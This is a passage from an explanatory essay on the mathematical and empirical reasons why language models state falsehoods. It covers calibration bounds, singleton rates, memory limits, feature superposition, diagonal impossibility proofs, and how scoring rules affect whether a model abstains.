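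*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for this transfer of details. A method that returns realistic images consistent with the measurements can't invent details larger than the "worst-case kernel size", the greatest distance between two realistic images that fit the same measurement. However, small false details are inevitable if the method is too stable or its set of reconstructions is too concentrated. Returning a wide range of possible images can avoid this, but then the doctor doesn't know which one is right.

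Iagaru and colleagues also cite a study of accelerated MRI scans reconstructed with commercial AI software. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the sequences, but 84.8% contained new artefacts. In two patients, the artefacts could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans confirmed there was no lesion.

### What carries over to text

The topological theorem does not apply to how a token is chosen. If a model gives "heads" and "tails" probability 0.5 each, the software can draw a number between 0 and 1 and output "heads" if it is below 0.5 and "tails" otherwise. This function jumps at 0.5, so it need not output anything in between. Prompts are also discrete, so there is no continuous path from one question to another.

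Jumps between outputs can also make a network unstable. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves that a classifier can be right on all its training and test data and still change its answer after tiny disturbances to nearly half of the examples. Smoothing the underlying function doesn't solve this, because the instability comes from forcing a choice near a boundary. For some prompts, a language model could likewise switch answers after a small change to its internal state.

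The averaging argument also mostly fails. When two answers are equally common, the best prediction under the usual loss gives each a probability of 0.5, and every sample is one of the two. Liu and colleagues extend their theorem to this loss, but they treat the list of probabilities itself as the output. The list (0.5, 0.5) resembles neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1), yet no user ever sees it. They also fine-tuned two language models on questions with two possible answers each, and found that the models' answers came to resemble common misconceptions slightly more. That experiment measured overlap in spelling, and it doesn't show that the models blended two valid answers. (*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality (2026)* describes a more relevant way for an optimal model to err, in which limited memory forces it to give some false statements the same confidence as facts.)

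A model can still combine valid parts into an invalid output. If a person's birthday might be 3 July or 15 June, a model that chose the day and month independently would sometimes write "3 June". A language model normally chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so it can avoid this error if it has learned how the tokens depend on one another. The trigram model that writes "his mind" after "She" fails in the same way, because "She" is outside the context it uses.

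Interpolation could also happen in a language model's hidden states. Suppose one hidden state gives answers A, B and C scores of 6, 0 and 4, and another gives them 0, 6 and 4. A scores highest in the first and B in the second. Because the output layer is linear, a state halfway between them gives scores of 3, 3 and 4, so C now scores highest, though it did not in either original state. This would be a textual counterpart of the repeated shapes, but none of these studies tests for it in a language model.

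The kernel argument is the strongest. If two people share a name and the prompt doesn't distinguish them, no model can give the right birthday for both with a single answer. The same is true if the prompts differ but the model's hidden states are identical. If the states differ by only 0.01, giving the right answer 99% probability in each case would require the gap between the two answers' scores to change by about 9.2, so the two answers' output weights would have to differ by a vector of length at least about 920. If the weights were more alike, the model would give at least one right answer less than 99% probability, and might get it wrong. But a language model, unlike software that must return one image, can name both possibilities, ask which person the user means, or say that it doesn't know.

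## Errors that remain when the loss is as low as it can be

A language model can state falsehoods even if training reaches the lowest possible loss. The training text may leave out a fact, or the network may be too small to store every fact in the text. Researchers have proved a theorem about each possibility, and both theorems hold even without spurious minima.

### Writing statements and judging them

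The theorem about missing facts compares writing true statements with telling true statements from false ones, a task Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors. Half of the Is-It-Valid examples come from p, and the other half are picked at random from E.

Any language model can act as a classifier for this task. If p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to statement x, count x as valid when p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The theorem is then

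err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model misclassifies.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is usually small.
- δ is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of statements above the threshold. It measures how far the model's total probability for A is from the true probability.

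The proof handles the statements above and below the threshold separately. The model outputs each false statement above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, but that statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model therefore writes these falsehoods at least twice as often as they appear as mistakes in the test.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the true statements it rejects. Their total probability under p is p(B), where B is the set of all statements below the threshold, and they make up p(B)/2 of the test. The model's probability for B differs from p(B) by δ. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability for B, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest belongs to false statements, so the model produces false statements at least that often.

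### A thousand birthdays

Suppose a model writes statements that each give one person's birthday. There are 1,000 people, all equally likely to come up, and 365 possible dates, so 1,000 of the possible statements are true and 364,000 are false. The training text gives the birthdays of 800 people and never mentions the other 200.

The model minimizes its loss by giving each known birthday its true probability of 0.001 and spreading the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 73,000 statements about the other 200 people, so each of those statements gets about 2.740 in a million. That is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, or about 2.747 in a million, so the classifier rejects them all, including 200 true ones. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the true examples and none of the false ones, which gives err_iiv = 0.1. The known birthdays have a total probability of 0.8 both in the model and in reality,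 so δ is zero. By the theorem, at least 19.7% of the model's statements are false, and the actual figure is 19.9%.

A more cautious model could give the known birthdays a total probability of 0.99 and leave 0.01 for the rest, so only about 1% of its statements would be false. But people whose birthdays are unknown still come up 20% of the time in new text, and this model gives their true birthdays very low probabilities. Its expected loss on new text is therefore about 0.43 nats per statement higher than the first model's, even though the first model produces many more false statements.

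### Why good and bad minima are both calibrated

The theorem would be of little use if training usually left δ large. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't, and Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, give the calculation step by step. Multiply the probability of every statement in A by 1 + α, then divide all the probabilities by 1 + αp̂(A) so that they still add up to 1. The loss becomes

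ℓ(α) = L(p̂) + log(1 + αp̂(A)) − p(A) log(1 + α),

where L(p̂) is the original loss. Its derivative at α = 0 is

ℓ′(0) = p̂(A) − p(A).

This is the model's probability for A minus the true probability, so its size is δ. If the model gives A too much probability, a small negative α lowers the loss. If it gives A too little, a small positive α lowers it. At a local minimum, neither change can lower the loss, so δ must be zero.

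For the cautious model, the derivative is 0.99 − 0.8 = 0.19, so gradient descent would shift probability away from the known birthdays and towards statements about the other people, which are nearly all false.

The calculation uses only the slope of the loss, so it applies equally to global minima, spurious minima and saddle points. A model that has learned nothing might give all 365,000 birthday statements the same probability. None is above the threshold, so A is empty and δ is zero. The model is therefore calibrated in the sense the theorem requires, yet 99.7% of its statements are false. If it were stuck at a spurious minimum, a better optimiser could bring that figure down to 19.9%. Going lower would require more facts or a model that isn't calibrated.

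The argument holds only if small changes to the network's parameters can produce this rescaling, at least approximately. That might not be possible for a network in one of Christof and Kowalczyk's traps, where all nearby parameter settings compute affine functions. It seems plausible that large language models are flexible enough to meet the condition, but nobody has proved it.

The loss in this argument is also the expected loss on new text, not on the training text. A model that only repeated the 800 birthdays in its training text would have a lower training loss than the calibrated model and would never produce a false statement. The difference between the two losses matters less when a model trains on each document once, because every document is then new to it and the average training step reduces the loss on new text. With many passes over the same text, calibration on new text can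 get worse.

Kalai and colleagues reproduce some direct evidence of calibration from OpenAI, which tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it less so. These measurements don't cover open-ended statements, where the number of possible falsehoods is far larger.

### Facts that appear once

In practice, nobody can list the facts that a training text leaves out, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate how often they would come up. The number of items that appear exactly once in a sample, divided by the size of the sample, estimates the probability that the next item will be one that the sample doesn't contain.

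To see why, suppose each birthday statement has probability μ of being about a particular person. The chance that this person never appears in N statements is (1 − μ)^N, so they add μ(1 − μ)^N to the expected probability that the next statement is about someone new. The chance that they appear exactly once is Nμ(1 − μ)^(N−1). Dividing by N gives μ(1 − μ)^(N−1), their contribution to the expected fraction of statements about people who appear only once. The two contributions are almost equal when μ is small.

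Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first used this estimate to predict hallucinations. It applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from any pattern. The later theorem by Kalai and colleagues also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as an answer. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr, the singleton rate, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N, the number of training examples. The term m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays.

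If 20% of birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, but the formula's correction terms can lower this minimum considerably. With δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% for 100 million training examples and 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 examples, the formula gives no minimum above zero.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose 100 statements mention ten famous people eight times each and 20 others once each. The singleton rate is 20%, although two-thirds of the people appear only once. The model may have memorised the birthdays of those 20 people, so its errors don't have to be about them. The singleton rate is used to estimate how often questions will be about people who never appear in the text.

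Nothing in the training text depends on the birthdays of these absent people, so the proof can treat those dates as chosen at random after training. A classifier that is already fixed can't do better than chance on them, so its expected error rate on these people is one half. The Is-It-Valid bound doubles this rate, which gives the full probability of the missing facts.

Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can nearly reach this limit. They describe an algorithm that memorises every answer in the training text. For other prompts, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. The algorithm is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most the singleton rate plus a small correction. If 20% of birthdays are singletons, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on birthdays is therefore about 20%.

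The prediction can fail without its assumptions. Kalai and Vempala's original result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability. *Innovation* points out that without the assumption of equal expected probabilities, the error term grows with the number of training documents, so the guarantee disappears for a large enough corpus.

### Tests of the prediction

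Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often facts appeared in the training data and measured how often the models hallucinated. A monofact is a fact that appears only once in the data. Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. They trained these on 10,000 lists, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of monofacts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

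Under the theorem, the hallucination rate must be at least the monofact rate minus the miscalibration, so a hallucination rate of 50% at the upper end doesn't contradict it if the models were badly calibrated. Miscalibration rose with the share of monofacts. But a bigram model also has to choose a film's year from its genre alone, which would cause errors even for facts it had seen many times. Data with few monofacts also tend to contain fewer different facts, so the model has fewer items to mix up. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the errors came from missing facts.

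Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies. Hallucinations were again less common when fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately made some models less calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. In one test with T5-Small and a monofact rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same.

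According to the theorem, the minimum error rate falls as miscalibration increases, but that doesn't mean more miscalibration always helps. When Miao and Kearns repeated biographies late in the training of the GPT-2 models, hallucinations became more common. Repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8–10%.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, tested a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, on predicting the chemical formulas of materials. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. On held-out materials from the same database, a higher share led to both more hallucinations and more correct predictions of materials the model had not seen.

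Their explanation is that some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. If a plausible candidate has a probability γ of being true, a model that proposes such candidates will make γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. With γ = 0.5, that is one discovery for every falsehood, and with γ = 0.1, it is one for every nine. Guessing birthdays is much worse, since a random guess is right only once in 365 attempts. A chemist can test a list of candidates, so a model that guesses may still be useful in chemistry.

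Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models on the same data for three or five passes instead of one. In these models, calibration got worse as the share of monofacts rose, and the number of discoveries no longer increased with that share. This fits the view that calibration on new examples depends on not repeating the training data too many times. They did not report whether hallucinations changed in the same way.

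### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to any model, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small, which is expected mainly for base models. In a talk about the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero, since a model can learn to say "I don't know".

The theorem holds whatever makes the classification fail, so it is compatible with many causes of error, including spurious minima. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking a model to decrypt a message without the key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient method can recognise the right answer, so a calibrated model will usually give a wrong one, however much text it was trained on. A model could also fail the Is-It-Valid test because training ended at a poor setting of its parameters. The birthday example shows only that errors remain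 even when training doesn't fail in this way.

The bound also does not explain why a model would assign 90% probability to one wrong date and repeat it across attempts. A calibrated model that knows nothing about a person will usually give a different date on each attempt, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Kalai.

Authors and publishers usually mention a book or article in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala noted that their result therefore gives no statistical reason for a base model to invent references, although models were notorious for doing so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that the network may invent references because it stores titles less reliably than a database would.

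### When memory runs out

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Anxin Guo and Jingwei Li study what happens when a model has seen every fact but can't store them all. They treat every claim outside the training data as false, so no facts are missing from the data and the model only has to recognise the claims it has seen. Computer scientists call this task membership testing.

For each claim, the model gives a score between 0 and 1. Guo and Li measure its memory by the number of bits of information that the finished weights contain about the set of facts. They prove that when facts are very rare among plausible claims, the minimum number of bits per fact is

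KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log₂(P(s)/Q(s)),

where P is the distribution of scores for facts and Q is the distribution for false claims. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The theorem uses the pair of distributions with the smallest divergence among those that meet a chosen limit on errors.

The simplest case is a model that accepts every true claim and a fraction ε of the false ones. Its output distribution on true claims, P, puts all its weight on "accept", and its distribution on false claims, Q, puts weight ε there, so the model needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

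A million people with one birthday each give 365 million possible pairs of a person and a date, of which 364 million are false. With 5 bits per fact, ε is 1/32, so the model accepts all the true birthdays and about 11 million false ones. A simple way to do this is to compute a 5-bit code for each true date, store it with the person, and accept any date that has the same code. For each person, about 11 wrong dates have the same code as the right one.

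The model could accept fewer false claims by rejecting some true ones. According to the formula, if it rejected a fifth of the true birthdays, it could cut the number of false ones it accepts from about 11 million to about 2.6 million with the same memory. Changing the acceptance threshold can trade one type of error for the other, but it can't reduce both beyond the limit set by the memory.

Birthdays are a mild case, because each person has only 365 possible dates, and storing one exactly takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. If the list of people is fixed, a model with 5 bits per person could store 59% of the dates exactly and say "I don't know" about everyone else, without accepting any false dates. If each person instead had a 13-digit identification number, exact storage would take about 43 bits, and the same memory would cover only 12% of the people. But a model that accepted one false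 number in 32 would still need only 5 bits per person. As the number of plausible alternatives grows, storing every fact exactly eventually takes too much memory, while a model that accepts a small, fixed fraction of false claims needs no more than before.

### Why the errors can look like facts

Guo and Li prove that a model with too little memory minimises log loss by giving some false claims exactly the same score as the facts. Under log loss, a true claim with score x adds −ln x to the loss and a false one adds −ln(1 − x). The best model gives every fact the same high score, gives a fraction q of false claims that score too, and gives the rest, which are most of the false claims, a score of 0. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. Users cannot use the scores to separate the high-scoring false claims from facts, as they could in theory if the model gave doubtful claims middling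 scores.

With 5 bits, for instance, the model might give a score of 0.9 to every true birthday and to one in 32 false ones. Any threshold that rejects those false birthdays also rejects all the true ones.

The best value for this shared score depends on how the loss weighs true and false claims. If the two groups count equally, it is 1/(1 + 1/32), or about 97%. If the model is instead tested on all 365 million pairs with equal weight, only about 8% of the claims it accepts are true, so the best score is about 8%. Limited memory therefore makes the model give some false claims the same score as facts, but that score is high only if true claims make up a large enough share of the training or test questions. This may well be the case in ordinary conversation, since people ask about true things more often than about random combinations of names and dates.

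This theorem describes an error that no optimiser can remove. Of the four sources described earlier, the error belongs to the architecture, because a larger network would have more memory. The theorem compares facts with claims labelled as false, but the text used to pretrain language models rarely has such labels.

### Testing the memory theorem

Guo and Li trained small transformers, with about 8,800 to 33,000 parameters, to recognise 15,145 random 15-letter strings among all possible strings of that length. As predicted, the networks gave some false strings the same high scores as true ones. When they gave the true strings more weight in training, the networks missed fewer of them but accepted more false ones.

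The results did not match the theory exactly. When true strings had little weight, the scores for both groups spread out instead of gathering at one or two values. But in a detailed comparison, the information in the middle-sized network's scores exceeded the theoretical minimum for its error rates by only about 12%.

In another experiment, Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with about 2 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on 10,000 facts of two kinds, random 13-digit numbers and real ISBNs (the numbers that identify books). The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Across 12 runs, the excess over the theoretical minimum was between 14% and 22%. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but made little difference to the final trade-off between memory and errors.

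These figures show that the networks efficiently used the information they had stored, but not that they had stored as much as they could, so they are weaker evidence about spurious minima than they may seem. A network that got stuck after storing half as many bits could come just as close to the minimum for its own, higher error rate.

### How much a parameter can store

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in earlier experiments that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Guo and Li found a similar figure for their small transformers. In the LoRA experiments, however, the models stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter trained. Guo and Li attribute the lower figure to LoRA, which makes small adjustments to an existing model and can't rebuild it around a new table of facts.

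At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 16 billion bits. That would be enough for the birthdays of about 1.9 billion people if the model stored nothing else and already had a list of their names. A real model must also store grammar, vocabulary, programming languages and many other facts. Guo and Li argue that training prioritizes such general knowledge because it lowers the loss on far more text than any single birthday does. The memory left for rare facts could therefore be small even in a very large model, but nobody has measured it.

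In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) studied how model size affects the references models give, the case the singleton rate does not explain well. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow subjects with fewer than 50. An automated system then checked the title, authors, year and other details of 8,913 references against online databases.

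Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the number of parameters and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in how accurate the models' references were. Within single model families, these two factors explained 74–94%. Larger models gave more accurate references, as one would expect if storage capacity limited accuracy.

The effect of the topic is harder to interpret. A topic with many publications has more references to store, but its best-known works also appear more often in the training text. The models were not required to give particular references, so on a broad topic they could give the most famous ones. On a topic with fewer than 50 publications, some references may have appeared only once or never, in which case the missing-facts explanation would apply.

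### Features that share directions

Smith and colleagues attribute their results to the way networks may store concepts, or features, as directions in their hidden states. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all perpendicular. But a layer with n dimensions can represent many more than n features if their directions overlap. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call this superposition.

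If the directions for two features are not perpendicular, activating one also partly activates the other, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. This is called interference. For example, if two directions of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, activating the first at strength 1 gives a reading of 0.5 for the second, even though the second feature is absent. The problem is smaller if the two features rarely occur together, and networks can learn to let such features overlap.

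In a large space, each overlap is small, but there can be many. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/64. If 400 other features are active at strength 1, their random contributions add up to about 20/64, or 0.31. A feature stored at strength 1 would still stand out, but one stored at strength 0.3 could be hard to distinguish from these combined overlaps.

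Smith and colleagues base their model on this idea. They assume that a fact becomes stronger the more often it appears in training, and that background noise falls as the network gets larger. The network should then recall a fact when the fact's strength exceeds the noise. The pattern in their data fits this account, but they did not measure any directions or overlaps. They note that they can't test the separate assumptions about strength and noise with their data, and that other explanations could produce the same pattern.

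Interference between overlapping feature directions is a geometric explanation of errors that doesn't require a bad minimum. If a network has more useful features than dimensions, removing the overlaps would mean dropping some features, which could raise the loss. The parameters with the lowest loss may therefore produce a good deal of interference. This explanation doesn't require an attractor either, because overlapping directions can produce a false reading in a single step.

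Overlapping features need not cause errors. In theory, a system can sometimes recover them perfectly, even when there are exponentially more features than dimensions, as long as few are active at once. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) argues that language models fall short of this in practice. It measures the angles between features and uses the interference to predict which combinations of concepts will cause mistakes. Once the analysis accounted for the large-scale structure of the hidden states, interference predicted how well the models handled new combinations. This is more direct evidence than Smith and colleagues offer, but handling a new combination of concepts is a different task from recalling a birthday or the title of a paper.

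## Proofs that every model must hallucinate, and the option to abstain

Some proofs that hallucination is inevitable treat a language model as a function from questions to answers, or as a set of possible outputs, and show that it must fail somewhere. They make no use of loss, curvature or hidden states. None of them gives an error rate for a real model, and each has to exclude a model that always answers "I don't know" or count that answer as a failure. People still often cite them as settling whether hallucinations can be eliminated.

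### A truth that defeats every model on a list

Xu and colleagues work in a "formal world" where a function f gives exactly one right answer to every question. They say a model hallucinates if it gives at least one wrong answer at each stage of training.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the 19th century to compare infinite sets. First, number all possible questions. Then list the models, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. Finally, define the right answer to question 1 as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the result might look like this:

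| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Truth (f) | no | no | yes |

Each model is wrong about the question in bold, and the same trick works however long the list is. To make every model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose an answer to question i that differs from the answers of all the first i models. The model at position k is then wrong on question k and on every later question. (This takes more than two possible answers, but free text has plenty.)

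A computer program must be able to produce the list. The list can include every model that runs in polynomial time, which covers all existing language models, but it can't include every computable model. If it did, a program could compute f by working through the list, so f would be a model on the list and would have to differ from itself. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) wrongly treats a list of all computable models as computable. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by taking one model at a time and building a separate f for each.

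For any computable f, the program that computes f is a model that is always right about it. The theorem therefore shows that no single model is always right for every possible f, which is much weaker than showing that every model is wrong about the actual world. Xu and colleagues also note that the theorem does not apply to models that get information about f from outside their training examples, for instance by searching a database.

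The construction doesn't determine how often a model errs. Suppose we list both programs and questions from shortest to longest. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up about 16 gigabytes. If no shorter program computes the same function, all questions shorter than about 16 gigabytes come earlier in their list than the model does in its own, and the proof doesn't show that the model errs on any of them. If we instead put the model first in the list of programs, f contradicts it on every question. Each ordering gives a different f, and the theorem gives no reason to think that either resembles reality.

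### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it matters in practice. They even strengthen it by proving that there is a single truth about which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. (No program can compute the right answers in that case.)

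Their reply is that infinitely many errors can still be very unlikely. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads. There are infinitely many ways to need more than 20 tosses, but their total probability is only about one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues therefore measure the probability that a model gives an unacceptable answer to a question drawn from some distribution, such as the questions that users ask. They prove that a training method can almost certainly bring this probability below any chosen level, whatever the truth and whatever the distribution, under these conditions:

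- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions the model will face.
- The training answers are acceptable.
- There is enough training data. Knowing in advance how much is enough also requires a limit on how common long questions are.

The proof uses a method that memorises every training question with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. It fails only on questions that were not in the training data, and these become rarer as the data grow. But the amount of data needed can be enormous, since 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ different strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case, because they assume nothing about how language works. They don't recommend the memoriser for practical use. They argue that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must be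 the data or the algorithm, including the computation it requires, rather than the diagonal argument.

This is consistent with the statistical bound for base models. The memoriser's failure rate is the probability that a question is new, which the singleton rate estimates. More data can make this failure rate as small as we like, but it may still be large for any particular dataset.

### Validity and breadth

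A model could avoid errors by producing very few kinds of output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes this tradeoff as a tension between validity and breadth. There, a "language" is any infinite set of valid outputs, which could stand for true statements. The learner has a list of candidate languages, sees valid examples one at a time, and has to produce new valid ones. For any such list, some algorithm stops making errors after a finite number of examples, even if an opponent chooses their order.

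For example, suppose candidate n contains every integer from −n upwards, and one further candidate contains all integers. The learner can safely produce new positive numbers, which are valid in every candidate. Covering the whole language is harder, because if the lowest example so far is −5, the language might start at −5 or at −50, or have no lowest number. A learner that stops at −5 may leave out infinitely many valid outputs, but one that goes lower may produce invalid ones. More examples don't remove this uncertainty, because any finite set of them has a lowest number.

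*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that the same conflict between breadth and avoiding invalid output arises for most interesting collections of languages when the examples are random. A model has breadth if it can produce every valid output it has not yet seen. If a model had breadth and never produced anything invalid, we could identify the true language by comparing the candidates with the model's possible outputs. But older theorems show that for these collections, no method can reliably identify the language from valid examples alone. The paper's result covers every model that generates text one token at a time.

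Examples of invalid outputs remove the conflict. In the whole-number example, a learner given −5 as a valid example and −6 as an invalid one can identify the language exactly. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that full breadth without errors is possible for any countable collection when the learner gets both valid and invalid examples. They suggest that post-training can help because it gives the model feedback on bad outputs.

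Both requirements are extremely strict. An invalid output counts against the model even if its probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Language models commonly give every string some positive probability. Kalai and Vempala point out that such models necessarily hallucinate with positive probability, and this follows without any further theorem.

The tension also depends heavily on how breadth is defined. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) finds it under every formal definition considered in earlier work. But *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that a learner can eventually avoid errors and still cover a positive fraction of the language. In the example, the non-negative numbers make up half of all whole numbers, counting outwards from zero. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) continues this work by studying how broad a learner's output can be.

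### Learning in an open world

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) rejects the diagonal proof but defends its conclusion. Real inputs have a limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and the training data could in theory include them all. Bowen Xu also objects to counting every answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, because "I don't know" differs from it but isn't false.

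The paper's own argument starts from an "open world", in which the future need not resemble the past and a system will meet tasks that nobody planned for. It uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day, expects this to continue, and is then slaughtered. A model can in principle correct a false memory, because the right answer was in its training data, but no finite experience can guarantee that a model will generalise correctly to a new case.

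This is the philosophical problem of induction. No learner, whether a person or a language model, can guarantee its predictions. But a failed prediction is a hallucination only if the model presented it as fact. A model that called the outcome likely would have made no false claim.

Bowen Xu argues more convincingly that a detector, a second model that filters out errors, must also generalise to new cases, so it can fail too. The same is true of a model that decides when to abstain. However, the argument doesn't show how often these models would fail, and such failures could be rare when conditions change slowly.

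### An auction inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, considers how a model combines what its parts know. The paper pictures parts such as attention heads as bidders in an auction, where each bids to influence the answer. A part's payoff is the value it places on the answer minus a payment. Ideally, the auction would have four properties:

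- Truthfulness: no part gains by misreporting its knowledge, whatever the others do.
- Conservation: the payments add up to zero, which Karpowicz interprets as creating no information from nothing.
- Participation: no part with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that these four can't all hold when the parts "contest" a fact, which roughly means that every part holds it. A classic theorem from economics largely fixes the payments in any truthful and optimal auction. In a simple case with two parts, the payments can add up to zero only if

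V(both) − V(first) − V(second) + V(neither) = 0,

where V is the value of the best answer when those parts reveal what they know. If both hold the same fact, worth 1, the left side is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the payments can't balance. If they hold different facts worth 1 each, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and they can.

The result depends on several assumptions, most of which Karpowicz states. Honesty must be each part's best policy whatever the others do. Other known auctions balance if honesty only has to be best on average. The value that a part places on an answer must vary smoothly with its knowledge. The range of possible answers must be limited, because the conflict disappears if a single answer can express the whole relevant truth. Karpowicz adds that the theorem doesn't prove that any output is false or that every model fails.

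The auction is the hardest assumption to accept. Training adjusts all the attention heads together to reduce one loss, so they don't choose bids to maximise their own payoffs. It is also unclear whether anything in a language model corresponds to the payments, or why they would have to add up to zero. The paper gives two further versions of the argument, one based on probability forecasts and the other on a transformer's output scores. In both, the imbalance measures how much more confident the model is than its parts. In the transformer version, however, dividing the same model into different parts changes the imbalance without changing the output. Karpowicz leaves empirical tests to future work.

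### What happens to "I don't know"

Each of these arguments must justify excluding a model that always abstains. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which gives another diagonal proof, is especially explicit about this. Its example is a request for a sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces is therefore wrong, and the paper counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task.

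| Argument | Treatment of a model that always abstains |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | They agree that it never hallucinates, and limit their conclusion to "useful" models that eventually answer an unfamiliar question |
| Suzuki and colleagues | A blank is an error unless it is among the acceptable answers |
| *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* | Refusing "reveals incompleteness" |
| *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* | Refusing fails the task |
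| Kalavasis and colleagues | A model that only outputs "I am a language model" is always valid but has no breadth |
| Bowen Xu | It gives up generalisation, which an intelligent system needs |
| Karpowicz | It is truthful but fails to use relevant knowledge |
| Kalai and Vempala | It predicts text badly, so their bound does not apply |

These are sensible requirements for a useful model, but they weaken the conclusion. The proofs then show only that a model must either state some falsehoods or leave some questions unanswered, which few people would dispute.

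A model can also abstain selectively, like a program that answers only the questions in a fixed table. If "I don't know" never counts as an error, the diagonal argument can contradict only a model's answers to unfamiliar questions, because the training examples come from f. Bowen Xu objects that a system that has learned "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x" should be able to work out 1\*2. This is a good reason not to abstain on every new question, but it doesn't justify guessing facts that the model can't work out from what it has learned, such as a stranger's birthday.

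Karpowicz's main example has a good answer. In it, a model knows that two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but it doesn't know the outcome. The model could say exactly that. Karpowicz grants that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that it "may appear irritating and unsatisfying" compared with an invented outcome, but many users would surely prefer the truthful reply.

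### When a guess beats a blank

Whether a model learns to abstain depends partly on how developers score it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − c(1 − p).

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers (c = 0), so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero. With a penalty, answering is better only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty should therefore be t/(1 − t).

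| Confidence needed to answer | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

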